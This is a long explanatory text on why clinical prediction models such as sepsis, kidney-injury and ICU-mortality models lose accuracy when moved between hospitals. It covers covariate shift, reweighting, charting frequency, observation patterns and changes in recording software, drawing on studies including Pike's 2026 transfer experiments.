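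The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two identical distributions is zero. A divergence of 1.39, using natural logarithms, means that a typical bilirubin value from the first hospital is about four times as likely there as at the second. Two bell curves of equal width would have this divergence if their centres were 1.7 standard deviations apart.

The difference in racial mix can't explain a gap this large. The same formula applied to the two racial mixes gives 0.36, and bilirubin's divergence could not exceed that if bilirubin were distributed identically within each racial group at both hospitals. Other differences between the patients, the laboratories' methods, or doctors' decisions about whom to test must also contribute. Testing decisions matter because a bilirubin value exists only for patients whose doctors ordered one. Khoshnevisan and Chi call the gap covariate shift, by which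 they mean any discrepancy that comes from different patient populations. The formal definition also requires that patients with the same values run the same risk at both hospitals, which they don't show.

Race in a health record is a label that a patient chose or a clerk entered from a short list. It can be correlated with ancestry, income, diet, insurance and the quality of earlier care, but it doesn't measure any of them, and the correlations in Delaware may not match those in Minnesota. Hospitals also vary in how well they record it. One of the six systems in the kidney injury study seemed not to document ethnicity properly, so a difference in its figures may come from its record-keeping rather than its patients. The 22.5% and 2% race figures are good evidence that the two populations differ, but much weaker evidence of how they differ medically.

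### Reweighting the source hospital's patients

If the trouble is that the source hospital has the wrong mix of patients, an obvious remedy is to count some of them more than once. This is importance weighting, also called density ratio weighting. Each source patient gets the weight

w(x) = p(x at the target) / p(x at the source)

and training minimises the weighted error. The justification takes one line. The model's average error at the target is the sum of p_target(x) p(y|x) × error over all x and y. Multiply and divide by p_source(x), and the same sum becomes the average over source patients of w(x) × error. This only works if p(y|x) is the same in both places, so that it can stay put while p(x) is swapped. In the fever example, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for patients under 70 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the older ones. The fever-only model, refitted with these weights, gives 20%, which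 is the right answer for the target.

African American patients make up 2% of Mayo's patients and 22.5% of Christiana's. Adjusting Mayo's data to match Christiana by race alone gives each African American patient at Mayo a weight of 22.5/2 = 11.25 and every other patient a weight of 77.5/98 = 0.79, so each African American patient counts as much as about 14 others. In a sample of 10,000 Mayo patients, the 200 who are African American would account for 22.5% of the total weight.

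Giving so much weight to a few patients makes the results less stable. Statisticians estimate the loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 10,000² / (200 × 11.25² + 9,800 × 0.79²), or about 3,200, so the 10,000 weighted patients carry roughly as much information as 3,200 unweighted ones. The loss is much smaller in the other direction. Reweighting 10,000 Christiana patients to resemble Mayo's gives an effective sample size of about 8,100, because Christiana has plenty of both groups.

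Researchers can't tabulate p(x) directly for dozens of inputs, so they estimate the weights with a second model. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* merged the two hospitals' data, fitted a logistic regression to predict which hospital a patient came from, and used the odds of the target hospital as the weight. Merging 10,000 patients each from Christiana and Mayo would give 2,250 African American patients from Christiana and 200 from Mayo. Their odds of coming from Christiana would be 2,250 to 200, or 11.25, the same weight as before. The target hospital has to supply its patients' inputs but not their outcomes, which helps when it has no reliable sepsis labels.

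### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't make up for patients missing from the original data. If Mayo had no African American patients, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. If they made up 0.2% of its patients rather than 2%, the weight would be 112.5, so 20 people would stand in for 2,250, and the effective sample size would drop to about 390. Even at 2%, the 200 patients in Minnesota have to represent Delaware's African American patients in age, illness and everything else the weights don't account for.

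The model that estimates the weights can also be wrong. If the target hospital has more of the very young and the very old, a regression with only a linear term for age will miss both. Adding inputs brings a different problem. Lasko and colleagues note that a model can easily infer which hospital a record came from, because each site's habits affect its data. Even if the patient populations at Mayo and Christiana overlap well, a regression that identifies Mayo by how its nurses chart will give most Mayo patients a near-zero probability of being from Christiana, and the few exceptions will get very large weights.

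Ploddi and colleagues summarise the simulations in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson and colleagues, 2021) as showing that reweighting brought minimal benefit when the model had the correct form but significantly reduced its error when it didn't. No set of weights helps if p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given a patient's predictors, differs between the hospitals, because the source hospital's data then reflect the wrong probabilities for the target hospital.

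### Clinical tests of reweighting

The company Pacmed has a model that estimates the chance that an intensive care patient will die or be readmitted if discharged now. PyVideo's *Transferring clinical prediction models across hospitals using domain-adaptation techniques* describes how Pacmed turned to domain adaptation, a set of methods that use the target hospital's data to fit a model to that hospital. *Transferring Clinical Prediction Models Across Hospitals and Electronic Health Record Systems* (Curth, Thoral and van den Wildenberg, 2019) addressed the same problem. In 2020, Khoshnevisan and Chi wrote that most cross-hospital studies either matched up the inputs or addressed covariate shift with methods such as reweighting.

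The most relevant test for early warning is a sepsis study by Gao and colleagues, which Ploddi and colleagues review. Gao's team estimated the weights with logistic regressions and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), then trained weighted models. AUROC improved consistently, but the Brier score, which also reflects calibration, did not improve consistently, particularly for the more complex models.

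*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tested heart failure prediction when the data shifted over time, reweighting older records to resemble newer ones. The area under the precision-recall curve rose by 0.005 to 0.018 for two recurrent neural networks, for example from 0.573 to 0.587 when predicting a year ahead. These gains are small, and reweighting may not account for all of them, because the study also trained the networks to represent old and new patients similarly.

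### A kidney injury model trained on veterans

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind had trained it on the records of 703,782 US veterans, 94% of them men, and critics doubted that it would work as well for women. Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a study published in 2022. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) describes the study in detail.

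DeepMind had not released its model, so the Michigan team built an approximation using data from 278,813 veterans at 118 hospitals. The approximation uses 160 boosted decision trees and 1,467 inputs, and updates its prediction every six hours. The team then ran it on hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women and the average age was 57, compared with 69 for the veterans. They also continued training it on a fifth of Michigan's data, which added only ten trees.

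| AUROC for kidney injury within 48 hours | Veterans | Michigan | Michigan, with ten more trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Stage 2 or worse (creatinine at least doubled) | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.818 |
| Stage 3 or worse (creatinine at least tripled, or 4.0 mg/dL) | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| Needing dialysis | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.935 |

The first row of the table shows the model improving after the move, but its accuracy for stage 2 or worse fell by 0.119. It also overstated the risk at Michigan at every stage, more so for women. The ten extra trees corrected most of this, though they made the dialysis predictions slightly worse. No model was trained only on Michigan's records, so the table doesn't show how much better a purely local one might have done.

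A shortage of women in the training data does not seem to fully explain why the model was less accurate for women. For stage 3 or worse, the original model's AUROC among veterans was 0.711 for women and 0.839 for men. At Michigan it was 0.763 for women and 0.827 for men, and adding trees trained on Michigan patients narrowed the gap by raising these figures to 0.855 and 0.886. But when Cao ran the extended model on the veterans again, the AUROC for women fell to 0.691. If the shortage had been the only cause, adding Michigan's women should have improved the model's accuracy for female veterans too.

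The researchers tested whether patient characteristics explained the model's poor performance on female veterans. They drew a sample of Michigan women that matched the veterans in average age and in the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. If those characteristics had caused the poor performance, the model should have done about as badly on the matched sample, but it did about as well as it had on Michigan's women generally. Cao concludes that differences in how hospitals treat women are the likelier cause, which would make this a change in p(y|x) rather than covariate shift. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, she says more cautiously that patient characteristics weren't the only reason.

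A cautious reading is safer because the matching covered only four characteristics, and the one for heart failure is doubtful. Heart failure appeared in 23% of Michigan's women and 6.5% of the female veterans, although Michigan's women were younger. The researchers counted veterans' illnesses from the year before admission and Michigan patients' from the current stay, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Also, only 88 of the 41,443 six-hour periods in the test data for female veterans came before an injury of stage 3 or worse, and several of those periods may belong to the same woman.

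Race made little difference to the model's accuracy in either population, perhaps because 20% of the veterans were Black. The individual hospital mattered far more. Among the veterans' hospitals, which belong to a single national system, the AUROC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985. Chance at the smaller hospitals must account for some of that range, but the model still did not work equally well at every hospital, even though it had trained on patients from across the system.

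## How charting frequency changes what a model sees

Nearly every value in a chart is there because someone chose to collect it, so the record reflects staff decisions as well as the patient's condition. Statisticians call observation informative when the timing or number of a patient's measurements helps predict the outcome, apart from the values themselves.

### What the timing of a blood test predicts

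Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts survival. They took the records of all 669,452 patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked who was still alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they picked one test per patient at random and compared two simple models. Both used age, sex and race. One added the test result, while the other instead added the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

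For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were less likely to. Timing or result improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those (68%).

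Patients with a normal white blood cell count from a 4 a.m. test had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., the rate was 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 a.m. for patients who are doing well. Hospital inpatients make up a larger share of those tested early in the morning, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference.

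Their models were deliberately crude and used one test at a time, so the study doesn't show that timing would beat a full set of results. They also predicted three-year survival, which is very different from predicting sepsis in the next six hours. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* covers a task closer to early warning. In that intensive care study, a model that used only how often staff measured each variable, and how often it was missing, predicted 12-hour mortality with an AUROC of 0.76. A model that used the values scored 0.85, and one that used both scored 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance.

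Sicker patients generally have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted records for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as having severe disease had five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated healthy.

### How the hospital gets into the prediction

Lasko and colleagues explain how hospital practices affect recorded data. A disease's causes and effects in the body should be related in much the same way everywhere, but staff can't record most of this directly. They record observations, such as lactate results. These also depend on which tests staff order, when they order them, and which instruments and reference ranges the laboratory uses.

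The probability of outcome Y given the disease's true causes C and effects E, P(Y|C,E), doesn't depend on the hospital, but a model estimates P(Y|O), the probability given the observations O, which does. Adding more observations won't necessarily help a model transfer, because a powerful model with enough data can learn what a weekend test or a particular doctor's order means at the source hospital.

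The measured values are also a skewed sample. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect an abnormal result, so the lactate values in a database are probably higher than the unmeasured ones would have been. A model could correct for this if the chart recorded everything that prompted the order, but often it doesn't. For instance, a nurse may think a patient looks grey and ask for blood tests without writing down why. Statisticians call values missing for such unrecorded reasons "not missing at random", and *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* describes them as common in health records.

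Lasko and colleagues offer an argument, not a measurement. They know of no experiment that separates the harm done by local practice from the harm done by avoidable errors, such as mismatched outcome definitions.

### Charting at Mayo Clinic and Christiana Care

Khoshnevisan and Chi use "systematic bias" to mean differences between hospitals' health records that come from how the hospitals collect data. They found a large systematic bias between the records of Mayo Clinic and Christiana Care.

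| | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between vital signs | 44 minutes | 244 minutes |
| Average time between laboratory values | 38.1 hours | 47.8 hours |
| Vital-sign readings in eight hours, at that rate | 11 | 2 |
| Recorded events per visit | about 440 | about 50 |

Mayo recorded vital signs 5.5 times as often as Christiana but laboratory values only about 25% more often. Any problems that charting frequency causes between these two systems should therefore come mainly from the vital signs.

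The averages could reflect charting habits, patients' need for monitoring, or both. Intensive care staff chart far more than ward staff, so Mayo's figure would be lower if more of its patients were in intensive care. Mayo also has about nine times as many events per visit, which is more than the 5.5-fold difference in vital signs would produce. Longer stays or sicker patients could account for the rest.

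### The highest and lowest readings in a window

Developers often summarise a period by its highest and lowest readings. In a hypothetical example, the same patient spends eight hours in each hospital. The patient's heart rate averages 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and each reading is assumed to be independent of the others.

| | 11 readings (Mayo's rate) | 2 readings (Christiana's rate) |
|---|---|---|
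| Expected highest reading | 106 | 96 |
| Expected lowest reading | 74 | 84 |
| Chance that at least one reading exceeds 100 | 85% | 29% |
| Expected average | 90 | 90 |

The chance in the third row is 1 − 0.841ⁿ, where 0.841 is the probability that a single reading stays below 100 and n is the number of readings. The patient is the same in both columns, but the data that a model built at Mayo would receive at Christiana would make the patient look calmer. The average is safer because its expected value is the same at both hospitals, although it is more than twice as noisy with two readings.

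The same maximum is also weaker evidence that something is wrong when charting is more frequent. At Mayo's charting rate, a reasonably healthy patient like this one has a charted value of 106 or higher in nearly half of all eight-hour windows. At Christiana's rate, this happens in about one window in nine.

A real patient's heart rate reading resembles the one taken 44 minutes earlier. Eleven real readings therefore vary less by chance than eleven independent ones, and the true gap would be smaller than the table suggests. Staff at a hospital that charts rarely may also take extra readings when patients are sickest, which would narrow the gap further.

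Intensive care researchers have measured how charting frequency affects severity scores, which estimate a patient's risk of death from the worst values in the first 24 hours. Suistomaa, Kari and Ruokonen (2000), in *Sampling rate causes bias in APACHE II and SAPS II scores*, scored the same 69 emergency patients in several ways. The usual method used nurses' hourly notes and whatever laboratory tests doctors had ordered. Using monitor values every two minutes and blood tests every two hours instead raised average APACHE II and SAPS II scores by about 14%, and the average risk of death predicted by SAPS II rose from 23% to 31%. Eight patients (12%) died, so the usual prediction was already too high and the extra data made it less accurate.

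*The use of intensive care information systems alters outcome prediction* (1998) makes a similar comparison in 50 Dutch patients charted by hand and by computer at the same time. Automatic charting picked up more abnormal values for everything except temperature, and it raised predicted mortality by 15% to 25%, depending on the score. Both studies are small and old, but each keeps the patients the same, which comparisons between hospitals can't do.

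*A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health* covers 11,107 admissions to one intensive care unit. Predicted mortality was 15.5% using the values at admission and 19.3% using the worst values of the first day, while actual mortality was 16.3%. Some of the difference between the two predictions must come from patients who got worse during their first day.

How much charting frequency affects an early-warning model depends on the length of the window used to summarise readings. Khoshnevisan and Chi summarised vital signs every 30 minutes, which is shorter than the average gap between readings at either hospital. Most of their windows would hold at most one reading. When a window holds one reading, the highest, lowest and average are the same number, but many windows are empty.

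### Readings that go stale

Khoshnevisan and Chi filled empty windows by repeating the last vital-sign value for up to eight hours and the last laboratory value for up to 24 hours. If readings are evenly spaced, the latest vital sign is on average 22 minutes old at Mayo and about two hours old at Christiana.

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 85 mm Hg at one reading and then falls by 5 mm Hg an hour. Just before the next reading, the chart still shows 85 at both hospitals, but the true pressure is 81 at Mayo and below 65 at Christiana. Doctors try to maintain a pressure of 65 in septic shock. A model trained at Mayo has learned from values that were nearly current, so it will rely too heavily on old ones at Christiana. If the patient is recovering instead, the model will keep raising alarms after the pressure has improved.

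Charting gaps can also affect the outcome label. In Khoshnevisan and Chi's study, clinicians counted a patient as having septic shock if staff gave drugs to raise blood pressure or if pressure stayed low for more than an hour. A two-hour episode of low pressure would contain at least two readings at Mayo's charting rate, but at Christiana's it would contain one about half the time and none otherwise. The final labels also required a billing code for septic shock, which was labeled in 4.7% of visits with suspected infection at Mayo and 4.8% at Christiana. Either sparse charting caused few missed cases, or some other difference between the hospitals offset them.

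### Filled-in averages and missing-value flags

The less often staff run laboratory tests, the more often the software has to fill in an average value. If every test were repeated at exactly the hospital's average interval, a 24-hour limit on reusing the last result would leave average values in 37% of hours at Mayo and 50% at Christiana. Real tests come in clusters, so the true shares would be higher at both.

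Replacing a missing value with the average probably makes untested patients look too abnormal, because the average comes from patients whom somebody chose to test. Replacing it with a normal value makes some patients look too healthy, since some of the missing values would have been abnormal. *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients* warns that missing components can make severity scores and predicted mortality too low.

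A missing-value flag lets a model learn the risk of untested patients. In *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, Groenwold (2020) used simulated data to show that this works well until testing habits change. He created 20,000 patients with two risk factors, one of them unobservable. Doctors measured the other in about half the patients, mostly those at higher risk. The outcome occurred in 34% of all patients and about 20% of the unmeasured ones. He trained a logistic regression that replaced missing values with the average and included a flag for them, then applied it to 20,000 new patients under different testing habits.

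| Who gets measured where the model is used | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly higher-risk patients, as in training | 0.699 | under 1 point too low |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 4 points too low |

With testing habits unchanged, the model did better than one trained and tested on complete data (0.663), because a doctor's decision to measure revealed something about the hidden risk factor. When everyone was measured, the model treated them all as the kind of patient doctors used to measure, and overstated their risk. When measurement was random, it gave half the patients a low risk for no reason, and ranked patients little better than chance.

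The simulation had only one usable input, so its flag strongly affected the predictions. Any single flag would probably do less harm in a model with 48 changing inputs. But hospitals that differ in one testing habit are likely to differ in others, and the errors could add up.

### Counts of tests

Some models use the number of recent tests as an input, but that number can reflect doctors' concern at one hospital and routine practice at another. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate at each of two hospitals. At the first, doctors repeat a lactate test within six hours only if they are concerned, which they are for 60 of the 100 patients who deteriorate and 90 of the other 900. A patient with a second lactate test then has a 40% risk of deteriorating (60 of 150), and a patient without one has a risk of about 5% (40 of 850). At the second hospital, a protocol repeats the test for everyone,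 so a patient with a second test has a 10% risk.

A model trained at the first hospital would give every patient at the second a 40% risk, four times their true risk, so staff would get alerts for all of them or none, depending on the alert threshold. p(y|x) differs between the hospitals because x includes what the staff did, even though the patients' bodies and true risks are the same. Reweighting the first hospital's patients therefore can't correct the error.

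Moving a model in the other direction does less damage. A model trained where every patient gets a second lactate can't learn anything from the fact that one was ordered. At the first hospital, it would miss that useful signal but would still be right on average.

A signal can differ between hospitals in direction as well as strength. In Agniel and colleagues' data, having had a cholesterol test was associated with better survival because doctors ordered it at check-ups. At a hospital that runs no check-up clinics and tests cholesterol mainly after heart attacks, having had the test could be associated with worse survival.

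### Whether models should use these signals

Clinicians use this kind of information all the time. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, as well as what it shows. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that the order for a 4 a.m. blood test reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which usually appear nowhere else in the record. Discarding the order would lose that information. Lasko and colleagues expect that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could disastrously reduce accuracy, because local practice affects almost everything in the chart.

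Unlike a clinician, a model with fixed weights doesn't adjust to a new hospital's testing habits. A radiologist who changes jobs soon learns that the new emergency department scans everyone with a headache, and stops treating a scan request as informative. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their timing data might only be useful at the two hospitals that supplied the data.

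A model that relies on doctors' orders may warn of problems they already suspect, as the first Epic sepsis model seems to have done at Michigan. A high performance score at the source hospital can therefore overstate how useful the warnings are, even at that hospital.

Using the model can also change charting frequency. If an alert leads doctors to order more blood tests, and the model counts blood tests, the alert raises the patient's next score. Groenwold worries that doctors could also gradually learn which measurements the model uses and start taking them in patients they otherwise wouldn't have measured. He expects this to happen less when the inputs are hidden inside the record software than when doctors fill in a score chart. Alerts could still prompt extra tests even if the inputs were hidden.

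These signals seem to help only modestly when a model already has the measured values. In the intensive care study of 12-hour mortality, adding measurement counts raised the AUROC by 0.01. That gain seems too small to justify using them in a model that a hospital will import unchanged, especially as Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, found no clear benefit from such inputs when he moved a Boston model to other US hospitals. They are easier to justify when a hospital trains a model on its own records and keeps retraining it as its charting habits change. In either case, a model without the counts and flags would still depend on charting frequency through the window maximums and stale readings.

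## Whether measurement patterns carry over between hospitals

In October 2026 Pike published a direct test of whether observation patterns (the timing, number and regularity of a patient's measurements) remain useful when a model moves to a new hospital. He trained models on Boston patients, varying only the kind of input, and compared them in Boston and at 204 other US hospitals.

The models predict whether a patient who is still in intensive care after 48 hours will die in hospital. Each patient gets one prediction, based on the measurements from those 48 hours. This is a simpler task than early warning, and it leaves out everyone who died or left the unit in the first two days. The inputs are of the same kind, though, and Pike arranged them in nested sets:

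- R1 is a snapshot at hour 48, mostly the latest recorded value of each measurement (42 inputs).
- R2 adds physiological trajectories, which summarise how abnormal the values have been, which way they are heading and how much they vary (326 inputs).
- R3 adds observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took each measurement (510 inputs).

Two patients can both have a lactate of 2.0 at hour 48, one after falling from 6.0 and the other after rising from 1.0. R1 treats them alike, while R2 separates them. R3 also includes that staff tested the second patient five times overnight. The difference in accuracy between R2 and R3 therefore estimates what the observation patterns add, although R3's 184 extra inputs can also change how a model uses the others.

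The training data came from 7,762 patients, 1,005 of whom died. Pike tested the models on 21,682 patients treated at the same Boston hospital from 2013 onwards, and on 43,878 patients in the eICU database. The three groups had similar death rates (12.3% to 13.7%) and nearly the same median age (66 or 67). He matched the Boston and eICU variables by hand and dropped those he couldn't match. He left the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, out of every model, and he left ventilation out of the models he moved to eICU.

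### From Boston to 204 other hospitals

| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, other hospitals | Log loss, later Boston patients | Log loss, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| R2, plus trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| R3, plus observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Lower log loss is better. A model that gave every eICU patient the average 12.3% risk would score 0.373. R1 scores 0.064 lower, and adding the trajectories lowers the score by another 0.014.

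The trajectories helped at most hospitals. R2 beat R1 at 91% of the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a fair comparison. When Pike redrew the Boston training patients at random 30 times and refitted the models, R2 beat R1 at the other hospitals every time. R2 also beat R1 with three other types of tree-based model, but not with a penalised logistic regression, which got worse as he added inputs.

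Observation patterns lowered log loss by 0.006 in Boston but raised it by 0.001 at the other hospitals, a difference that could be due to chance. R3 beat R2 in only 11 of the 30 refits and at 48% of the eICU hospitals. Large hospitals dominate the average. When Pike gave each hospital equal weight, R3 was worse than R2 by 0.003, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Observation patterns therefore made predictions slightly worse for a typical hospital importing the Boston model.

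### From many hospitals to Boston

Pike trained models on eICU patients and tested them at eICU hospitals that had supplied no training data. R3 beat R2 by 0.004, so observation patterns did help to predict death at these hospitals. The patterns had failed to carry over from Boston because the models trained there had learned a particular relationship between charting and death that did not hold at the other hospitals.

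He then moved the eICU models to Boston, where R3 still beat R2, by 0.005 on the 7,762 patients he had earlier used for training and by 0.004 on the later patients.

Training set size doesn't explain why the patterns transferred in only one direction. The Boston training set had about two deaths per input in R3, few enough for a model to pick up chance associations. But R3 still beat R2 in Boston, by 0.008 and 0.002, when Pike cut the eICU training data to match the size and death rate of the Boston set. Adding the 21,682 later Boston patients to the Boston training data also produced no clear benefit at the other hospitals.

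Pike suggests that variety in charting matters more than the number of patients. This is plausible because the roughly 200 hospitals in eICU probably include some with charting habits much like Boston's, while many of the habits in eICU don't appear in the Boston data. But the two datasets also differ in their patients, clinical practices and variable definitions, and moving a model between them changes all of these at once. Pike also ran the reverse transfer after seeing the main results, so this explanation is promising but unconfirmed. A cleaner test would train one model on patients from a few eICU hospitals and another on the same number of patients from all of them.

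### Removing half or three quarters of the measurements

To isolate the effect of charting, Pike kept the patients and hospitals the same and deleted readings at random until 50% or 25% remained. This simulates missingness shift, where hospitals differ in how often values are missing and which ones. He then recalculated all the inputs and ran the existing models without refitting them.

With complete records, the models trained and tested within eICU did better with observation patterns than without them, by 0.004. With half the measurements, that advantage fell to 0.0007, too small to be clear. With a quarter, the models with observation patterns did worse by 0.005. They also did worse, by 0.018, in a separate test where everything from the last 12 hours was deleted, as might happen if a data feed broke down.

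The models had learned to interpret gaps from complete charts. In intensive care, a patient whose heart rate nobody has recorded for six hours is unusual, and may be in an operating theatre or no longer receiving active treatment. After random deletion, ordinary patients have such gaps too, and the models cannot tell them from the unusual patients.

### Keeping the number of measurements the same

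Pike next tested timing separately from quantity, using the Boston models on eICU patients. He kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements and varied only which ones he kept. One version kept a random quarter, another favoured the most recent readings, and a third spread the readings across the 48 hours.

A nurse who charts a patient's heart rate every hour for two days records 48 readings. If only 12 are kept and they are evenly spaced, they are four hours apart. If the 12 are chosen at random, about one patient in six has no reading in the last six hours. If only the latest 12 are kept, the final hours are fully covered, but there are no readings from the first day and a half.

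Spreading the readings instead of choosing them at random lowered log loss by 0.007 for R2 and 0.043 for R3. The R3 reduction is about eight times the benefit that observation patterns gave in Boston. Favouring recent readings over random ones did not help R2, probably because it removes most of the trajectory, but it helped R3 considerably. Deleting the last 12 hours of readings raised log loss by 0.007 for R2 and 0.032 for R3 compared with deleting the same number at random.

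A hospital could chart as many values per patient as the source hospital and still get worse predictions from the model because it charts them at different times. The average time between readings doesn't show this, because two hospitals with the same average could have very different gaps, for instance if one charts at steady intervals and the other mostly at the start of each shift.

These experiments probably exaggerate some effects and miss others. Staff who chart less still measure the sickest patients most often, so a real sparse chart keeps some of the information that random deletion destroys. Deleting readings also removes physiological information, such as a brief fall in blood pressure, so even comparisons with equal numbers of readings don't fully isolate the effect of timing. The experiments show how sensitive the models are to changes in the record, but not how much accuracy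 a model would lose at a particular hospital.

### Three ways to repair the loss

Pike tried to recover the lost accuracy in three ways, each using data from the hospitals where the model will run. He tested the first two on the models trained within eICU. The first was to retrain the model on records thinned to the same degree as those it would receive in use. The second was recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its predicted risks with a slope and an intercept estimated from thinned records.

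| R3's log loss minus R2's (negative means observation patterns helped) | 50% of measurements kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | −0.0007 | +0.0050 |
| Retrained on thinned records | −0.0038 | −0.0041 |
| Recalibrated on thinned records | −0.0023 | −0.0002 |

Retraining restored the whole advantage of observation patterns, even with a quarter of the measurements. So a sparse chart can still contain useful patterns, and the harm came from the mismatch between the records used for training and those used for prediction. When Pike ran the retrained R3 models on complete records, log loss rose by 0.004 for the model retrained on half the measurements and by 0.018 for the one retrained on a quarter. The 0.004 increase is about as large as the benefit of including observation patterns. If a hospital retrained on sparse records and then bought monitors that chart automatically, its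 model could get worse even though its data had improved.

Recalibration recovered about half of the original advantage when half the measurements remained, but produced no clear recovery when only a quarter remained. After the 12-hour deletion, it cut R3's disadvantage from 0.018 to 0.008. The incomplete recovery makes sense because recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it can't help if missing readings have ranked a stable patient above a dying one.

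The third repair blended the predictions of the Boston R2 and R3 models. Pike used 10,909 eICU patients, separate from the test patients, to set the weight of each prediction. Compared with recalibrating R3 alone, the blend lowered log loss by 0.003 on complete records, 0.006 with half the measurements and 0.009 with a quarter. Letting the two weights vary freely lowered it by a further 0.001 or so. R3's weight fell from 0.50 on complete records to 0.26 with half the measurements and 0.09 with a quarter.

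With a weight of 0.09, the blend is mostly the R2 model, so much of its advantage over R3 in very sparse records probably comes from ignoring the observation patterns. A hospital that charts that rarely might do nearly as well with R2 and a simple recalibration, and would only have to run one model. The patients used to set the weights came from the same group of hospitals as the test patients. A hospital outside that group would first need to collect data on its own patients and their outcomes, and few single hospitals have 10,909 suitable intensive care stays.

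In these experiments, observation patterns lowered log loss by less than 0.01 at best, while a mismatch in timing raised it by several times that. R2 therefore looks like the safer choice for a hospital that can't keep retraining its model.

### Sepsis deaths and kidney injury

Pike cites two other studies from 2026 with broadly similar findings. In April, Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues posted *Observation-process features are associated with larger domain shift in sepsis mortality prediction* on the medical preprint server medRxiv. They used MIMIC-IV and eICU and, according to Pike, found that observation patterns made sepsis mortality models transfer less well.

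In August, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *From predictive signal to deployable value* in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*. According to Pike, the paper found that observation patterns added little to trajectories when predicting acute kidney injury in intensive care. This fits how doctors define the condition, which is partly by a rise in creatinine. A model that already follows creatinine over time may gain little from data on how often staff tested it.

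The sepsis study is only partly independent support, because it uses data from the same Boston hospital and the same collection of US hospitals as Pike's study. If the Boston hospital's observation patterns are unusually hard to transfer, both studies would reflect that. The kidney study adds a different outcome, which early-warning models commonly predict. But finding that patterns add little is a milder result than finding that they do harm. Neither study tested models in Europe, where charting may differ more.

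That is certain only for the sepsis study, whose two databases are both American. Pike doesn't mention where the kidney patients were treated.

### When one hospital changes its recording software

When a model moves between hospitals, the patients, staff and software all change at once. In 2008 the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases replaced its intensive care charting system, CareVue, with MetaVision, while its patients and staff stayed broadly the same. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used this switch to measure the effect of a software change alone.

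The public version of MIMIC-III hides the real dates of care, so most researchers mix patients from all years when they train and test. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive care stays to predict death in the unit. For each year from 2003 on, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients.

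Each type of measurement in the database has a numerical code, and the codes changed with the new software. Heart rate was 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision. For a model trained on the old codes, the heart-rate column would be empty for every new patient. The model's inputs also included whether staff had taken each measurement that hour and the time since the last one, so the records looked as if the whole hospital had stopped measuring heart rates.

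Nestor and colleagues grouped these 181 raw codes by hand into 68 clinical measurements, so that both heart-rate codes fed one column, and compared this version with the raw codes. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC between the first test year and any later one.

| Model | Raw codes | Grouped measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
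| LSTM (a recurrent neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a recurrent network designed for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining did not restore the performance of most models that used raw codes, because the old records still made up most of the training data. GRU-D's performance began to recover after about two years of new records. Grouping codes by hand worked better than two automatic methods, one that compressed the inputs statistically and one that matched codes by their written descriptions.

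Mixing data from different years hid much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues used raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 with the years shuffled but averaged 0.76 on future patients. With grouped measurements, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85.

Grouping the codes doesn't make staff measure at the same rate. Even before the switch, one blood pressure code was suddenly recorded more often in 2004. Some of the loss that remained after grouping may come from such changes in practice, and some from ordinary variation between years.

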